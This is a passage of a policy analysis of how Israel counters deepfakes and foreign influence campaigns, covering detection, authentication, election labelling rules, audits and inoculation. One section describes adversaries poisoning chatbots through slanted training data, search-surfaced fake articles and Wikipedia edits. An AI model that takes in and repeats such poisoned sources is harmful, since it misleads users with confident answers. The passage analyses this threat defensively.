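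Siman-Tov's studies make this objection more pressing, because the campaigns he describes directly attack the sources people rely on to identify fakes. During the June 2025 war, ISNAD accounts claimed that the Israeli media were hiding the damage from Iranian missiles. Someone who believed this would have little reason to trust a broadcaster's statement that a video is fake. A campaign that uses no deepfakes could therefore make a later deepfake more dangerous. Nobody has measured whether this has happened in Israel. The small effects found so far suggest Wilde is right that the damage can be limited, at least while most people still accept some of the same sources.

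### Polluting the sources of AI systems

People increasingly get those common sources through chatbots. Siman-Tov and Fridman argue that this changes the threat from campaigns that spread disinformation to the pollution of the sources people consult. Siman-Tov told Ifrah that hostile actors distort the information used "to train and feed" AI models. Training and feeding are two separate routes for this distortion.

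An adversary can try to influence a chatbot's answers through data poisoning, which means publishing large amounts of slanted material on the web in the hope that developers train their models on it. A quicker route is through web search. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and build the answer from what they find, so an adversary needs only a page that the search turns up, such as one of Doppelganger's false news articles.

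Polluted material is not always false. In their March 2026 paper, Siman-Tov, Citrinowicz and David describe an effort by the Iranian regime to edit Persian-language Wikipedia. It included gradually removing sensitive information and reframing important articles, partly to portray anti-regime protesters as violent. Wikipedia is a common source for language models, so such edits could affect people who never read it.

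A reader who doubts a post on X can check the account behind it. But a chatbot may blend several sources into one confidently worded answer, and even when it lists them, many users won't open the links. The damage may also be harder to undo. A platform can delete a fake profile in minutes, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from bad data. Siman-Tov and Fridman give no example of a polluted source that changed what a chatbot told Israelis, and they don't estimate how much material an adversary would need. The mechanism they warn about is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than Siman-Tov has for the fake profiles.

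## Detection, law and public resilience

In the 2022 memorandum, Antebi surveyed software for detecting forged videos and recommended new laws, public education and agreed procedures with the media. Siman-Tov's policy papers address the wider problem of how a state should organise itself against foreign campaigns, many of which need no forged video.

### Detection

Detection means examining a file for signs that somebody generated or altered it. People can try this by eye, for instance by looking for overly smooth cheeks or strange glare on glasses, tips Antebi takes from an MIT Media Lab guide. In a test described in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, nearly 1,300 North Americans correctly told real media from AI-generated media 51.2 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They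 did worst on still images, at 49 percent, and best on video with sound, at 55 percent. The generators have improved since then, so people are unlikely to do better now.

Software can compare a suspect voice with known recordings of the speaker, analyse facial features, or search for the blurred patches that editing sometimes leaves. Facebook held a contest for such programs in 2020, and the best entry detected about 65 percent of fakes. In March 2021, researchers at the US Army and the University of Southern California presented DeFakeHop, which uses features extracted from separate parts of the face to judge whether a video is fake. It was more than 90 percent accurate on every collection of videos they tried and reached 100 percent on some. The Facebook and DeFakeHop figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

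A detector's success on a research dataset is also a poor guide to how well it will detect fakes in circulation. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected material that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors performed about half as well on this material as on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

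Even a good detector can flag more real videos than fake ones when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, on real and fake clips alike, will catch 90 of the fakes but also flag 990 real videos. Only about one flagged video in twelve will be fake. A flag is more reliable when an editor checks a single suspicious clip, because that clip was more likely to be fake to begin with. False alarms also help politicians who want to disown genuine recordings.

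Antebi expected better generators to make automatic detection ineffective, perhaps quite soon, and nothing since then suggests she was too pessimistic. She advised governments to fund long-term research as well as current tools.

### Authentication

Authentication attaches information to a file so that its owner can prove it is genuine. The memorandum describes an early version from Microsoft, which stamped files digitally through its cloud service. In the general method, a camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can later recompute the fingerprint and use the matching public key to check it against the signature. If somebody has changed the file since it was signed, the fingerprint will not match the signature.

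Attaching a record of origin to a file has a big advantage over detection because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fakes. But the record has to reach the viewer. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and platforms often strip it out when they process an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open.

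A missing provenance record doesn't prove that footage is fake, because most genuine footage has none. A valid signature shows where a file came from, but the scene in it may still be fake, since somebody could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake video.

Authentication would have helped little in the INSS scenario, because nobody can produce a genuine recording of a meeting that never took place. It would help more in a case like Netanyahu's in March 2026, when people refused to believe real footage of him, but it would persuade only those who trusted whoever had signed the file.

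### What the courts could do

The experts in the simulation expected a court to ban publication of the clip if the government asked. According to Antebi, they accepted that a ban would restrict free expression and the public's right to know, but thought the danger to security would outweigh both. They doubted the ban would work, because people would keep forwarding the clip in WhatsApp and Telegram groups. They also saw grounds for asking the social networks to take the clip down, but the networks had no duty to agree.

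Many participants called censorship irrelevant for the same practical reason. They added that free expression would probably protect the people spreading the clip, which seems inconsistent with their confidence that the court would put security first. The practical objection is stronger, and it applies to the court as well as to censorship.

An Israeli ruling from the same year shows that a court order can't be counted on. Supreme Court justice Uzi Vogelman, ruling on a petition to the Central Elections Committee, defined a deepfake as a video that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe that a person had done or said something they had not. But he refused to order the video's removal because of the importance of free expression. The simulated clip was far more dangerous than an election video, so a judge might well have decided differently.

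Some participants proposed treating deepfakes as biometric forgery. A forger uses a person's face, voice and way of speaking without permission, much as a criminal might forge a passport. The Israeli authorities had not prepared for forged videos as they had for forged passports. Antebi adopted the idea and recommended that the law enforcement and digital authorities prepare on that basis.

The rule is attractive because officials would only have to decide whether somebody had used another person's likeness without consent, not whether a political statement was true. But it could also cover a satirist's impersonation, so the law would need an exception for satire. The rule would not cover a cheapfake such as the Gantz clip, in which the voice and face were Gantz's own.

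Other countries had already tried narrower laws. In 2019 Texas made it a crime to create or distribute a deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. California banned deceptive manipulated videos of candidates within 60 days of a vote. China has required clear labels on AI-made videos since January 2020, and makers and host sites that break the rule face criminal liability. All these laws depend on finding the person responsible, and Antebi notes that makers of deepfakes can stay anonymous or live abroad.

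### Labels in the 2026 election

Israel had its own labelling rules for the October 2026 election. Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who chaired the Central Elections Committee, issued them as temporary regulations. Eitan Ginzburg, a lawmaker on the committee, had asked him for protective measures, according to Ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*.

The rules apply to digitally created or substantially altered campaign material that viewers could mistake for the real thing. A label must stay visible throughout the relevant footage, and a recording must carry a warning at the beginning and the end. Omitting these may be illegal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel must enforce its new election rules for the age of AI* (2026). The rules cover substantial alteration by any means, so they probably apply to some cheapfakes too.

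In June 2026, Bezalel Smotrich's Religious Zionism party published a partly AI-made video showing Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who led a rival party, in political alliances that had never existed. Eisenkot's party petitioned the Central Elections Committee to have the video removed, arguing that it misled voters and broke the rules on fair campaigning, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel*. A label would have told voters that the scenes were invented, but the video would have stayed up, along with its suggestion that Eisenkot would join such an alliance.

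That suggestion is an ordinary campaign claim of the kind parties often make in words. Removal therefore seems justified only if viewers would mistake the scenes for real footage, and even then a prominent label would prevent most of the deception.

In July, the Likud party released another AI-made video of Eisenkot. In it, he turns away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embraces Mansour Abbas, who leads the Arab party Ra'am. Critics said the figure looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied intending the resemblance and replaced the figure with a woman. The cruelty of the image offended people, and labeling the video as AI-made would not have helped with that.

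Both videos came from parties that published them openly, and such parties are the easiest to regulate. The Jerusalem Post points out that the rules won't stop foreign governments or anonymous networks, and leave it unclear who is responsible when a fake appears on an unofficial account. The newspaper wanted a fast complaints procedure and penalties large enough to matter. Acting quickly is probably harder than setting penalties. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's First Elections in the Age of AI* warns that the election is over by the time platforms respond. The institute also calls Israel's election law outdated because its section on electoral corruption bans using curses and amulets to influence voters, but the law doesn't define interference in the digital age.

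### Siman-Tov's case for a wider response

Siman-Tov had complained before the previous election that the state was protecting the wrong things. In July 2022 he wrote INSS's *Cyber Challenges and Foreign Influence in the Upcoming Knesset Elections* with Tamir Hayman, a former head of military intelligence, and Amos Hervitz. They describe three kinds of attack on an election: disrupting the voting systems, stealing information and publishing it to sway opinion, and manipulating political debate on social media. The State Comptroller had just published a critical report on election security, but it dealt only with disruption of the voting systems.

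Siman-Tov, Hayman and Hervitz also found that nobody was really responsible for protecting political debate. A former head of the National Cyber Directorate had said that his agency did not need to deal with content because that was Shin Bet's job. But Shin Bet specialises in covert activity and was largely inactive on public social media. Intelligence agencies also have good reason to stay out of political debate, since foreign messages are mixed up with those of Israeli politicians. They recommended defining the threat, combining cyber and content expertise, and directly involving research institutes, fact-checkers and other civil organisations.

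Four years later, Siman-Tov and Fridman argued that the state still lacked a shared understanding of the problem and that each institution dealt with the part it knew. Intelligence agencies look for hostile operators, but secrecy stops them from exposing campaigns quickly and widely enough to alert the public. Government spokespeople try to put out a better message, which assumes that messages compete fairly. The justice system tries to identify false content, label it and have it removed.

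Siman-Tov and Fridman consider labels and removal necessary but not enough. A label works only if users act on it, and it does not address the strategy behind the campaign. As the "Daniel Omer" case suggested, exposing a campaign that aims to divide Israelis can even help it by giving people a reason to distrust genuine activists.

This is a good argument against relying on removal, but not against removing accounts early. When X closed the "Miriam Kozak" account, its operator lost more than 20,000 followers. If X had closed it at 200 followers, there would have been little reason to expose it. The argument also applies less well to a deepfake meant to cause a riot the same evening, because the harm comes from people believing the video, and a quick, credible label could prevent some of it.

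Their main proposal is a national concept, meaning an agreed account of what the threat is, what the response should achieve and who does what. They want the state to treat foreign interference as a permanent threat rather than one limited to election periods. Civil society groups and universities would become formal partners, with steady funding, access to technology and official recognition. The state would also develop ways to measure the threat and the public's resilience.

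They don't say what those measures would count. Views and fake accounts are the easiest to count, but neither shows whether anybody changed their mind. The State Comptroller cites a 2023 study which estimated that at least 32 million American Twitter users had been exposed to Russian activity in the 2016 American election. The study found no evidence of a meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A useful measure of resilience would have to track beliefs or behaviour over time, which is slower and more expensive than counting accounts.

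### What the State Comptroller found

The July 2026 audit by the State Comptroller largely supports Siman-Tov's complaint about responsibility. Israeli agencies recognised the threat in 2017, but by March 2026 the country still had no national policy or lead body. In September 2024, the Cyber Directorate sent the prime minister a plan he had requested. Nobody examined it for almost a year, until the Comptroller's office enquired and the prime minister's office passed it to the National Security Council. By August 2025, the council had dropped the subject, and the directorate was dealing only with influence campaigns that grew out of cyberattacks.

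The audit also gives some idea of how removal works. Security bodies and ministries send requests to the cyber department of the State Attorney's office, which forwards suitable ones to the platforms, and the platforms are free to refuse. The number of requests rose from about 8,600 in 2021 to more than 106,000 in 2024, and the platforms did not grant 15 to 25 percent of those they received. The department doesn't keep separate figures for foreign influence, so nobody can say how often removal succeeds against the campaigns Siman-Tov studies.

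The Comptroller recommended that the National Security Council draw up a plan for a government decision, and the council wanted a dedicated body with its own budget in the prime minister's office. Siman-Tov and Fridman call such a body correct and necessary, but expect it to repeat the old failures if its members don't first agree on the threat. Their objection to the term "foreign influence" in the report's title is a little unfair, because the Comptroller separates legitimate influence from covert efforts to harm the state, audits only the latter and cites an earlier article by Fridman on the distinction. The two sides disagree little in practice, and both want ways to measure the threat and a bigger role for civil society.

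### Free speech

Anyone who monitors political debate for foreign agents will also read what citizens write. In 2022, Siman-Tov, Hayman and Hervitz acknowledged that democracies restrict such monitoring by security agencies, but concluded that the danger of foreign exploitation "makes this a necessity". They set no limits of their own on it. Siman-Tov and Fridman are more careful in the 2026 paper, where they want any response to safeguard freedom of expression, transparency and public oversight.

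One way to do this is to judge behaviour instead of content, a European approach that a senior INSS researcher recommended in The Jerusalem Post in 2026. Officials would ask whether a network of bots, fake personas or coordinated accounts is spreading a message, not whether the message is true or proper. On this view, "a bot has no freedom of expression", so the state could act against the network without restricting Israelis' own opinions, however sharp.

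The approach is much better suited to countering ISNAD than a deepfake. In the simulated crisis, real Israelis were forwarding the clip to friends under their own names, so a rule against inauthentic behaviour would not have applied to them. Such a rule could also catch Israelis who have honest reasons to hide their names.

Leaving much of the monitoring to civil groups would keep the security services away from party politics, but it would also make those groups depend on government money. A minister could then favour the groups that mostly find interference on the other side. Siman-Tov and Fridman don't say who would choose the partners. INSS, where Siman-Tov works, already monitors foreign campaigns and could benefit from the proposal, so an independent panel to choose them would be a sensible addition.

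### Inoculation and excessive suspicion

Inoculation means teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance so that they can better resist them. Siman-Tov and Fridman recommend it only in passing, without describing a programme or citing a trial.

There is some evidence that people can be taught to recognise manipulation. In a British field study published in 2025, van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 376,000 Instagram users. When later asked a quiz question, users who had seen the video were 21 percentage points better at recognising emotional manipulation in a headline than users who had not, and the researchers could still detect an effect five months later. But only 806 people answered the quiz, and recognising a manipulative headline is very different from doubting a forged video of the prime minister.

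Other results are less encouraging. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with games meant to inoculate players against fake news. They found that the games had not made players better at telling true items from false ones, but had mainly made them more likely to call any item false. The deepfake training that Twomey and colleagues cite had a similar side effect.

In 2022, Antebi recommended government-funded campaigns, like those during the coronavirus pandemic, to show the public how easily anyone can make a deepfake. But she warned that a campaign that succeeded too well could lead to excessive suspicion, even of material from state institutions, and she asked for controlled campaigns with suitable reservations. The simulation's participants did not include this warning in their recommendations.

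Her warning matters most for campaigns with a vague message, such as "don't believe everything you see", which people can apply to any recording they dislike. Inoculation as Siman-Tov and Fridman mean it is at least about particular tricks, such as a foreign operator posing as a disappointed voter, which gives people something definite to look for. Either kind of campaign needs a test in which people judge real items as well as fakes, because otherwise a programme that only makes people cynical will look like a success.

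Israel has done little of either. The Education Ministry offers lessons on disinformation, but schools decide whether to teach them, and the State Comptroller wants them made compulsory from an early age. The website of the ministry's wartime project "Fake or Not" drew only about 9,000 visits in a year and a half. As of March 2026, no government body was responsible for informing the public about foreign influence, though the Cyber Directorate had kept up some of this work voluntarily.
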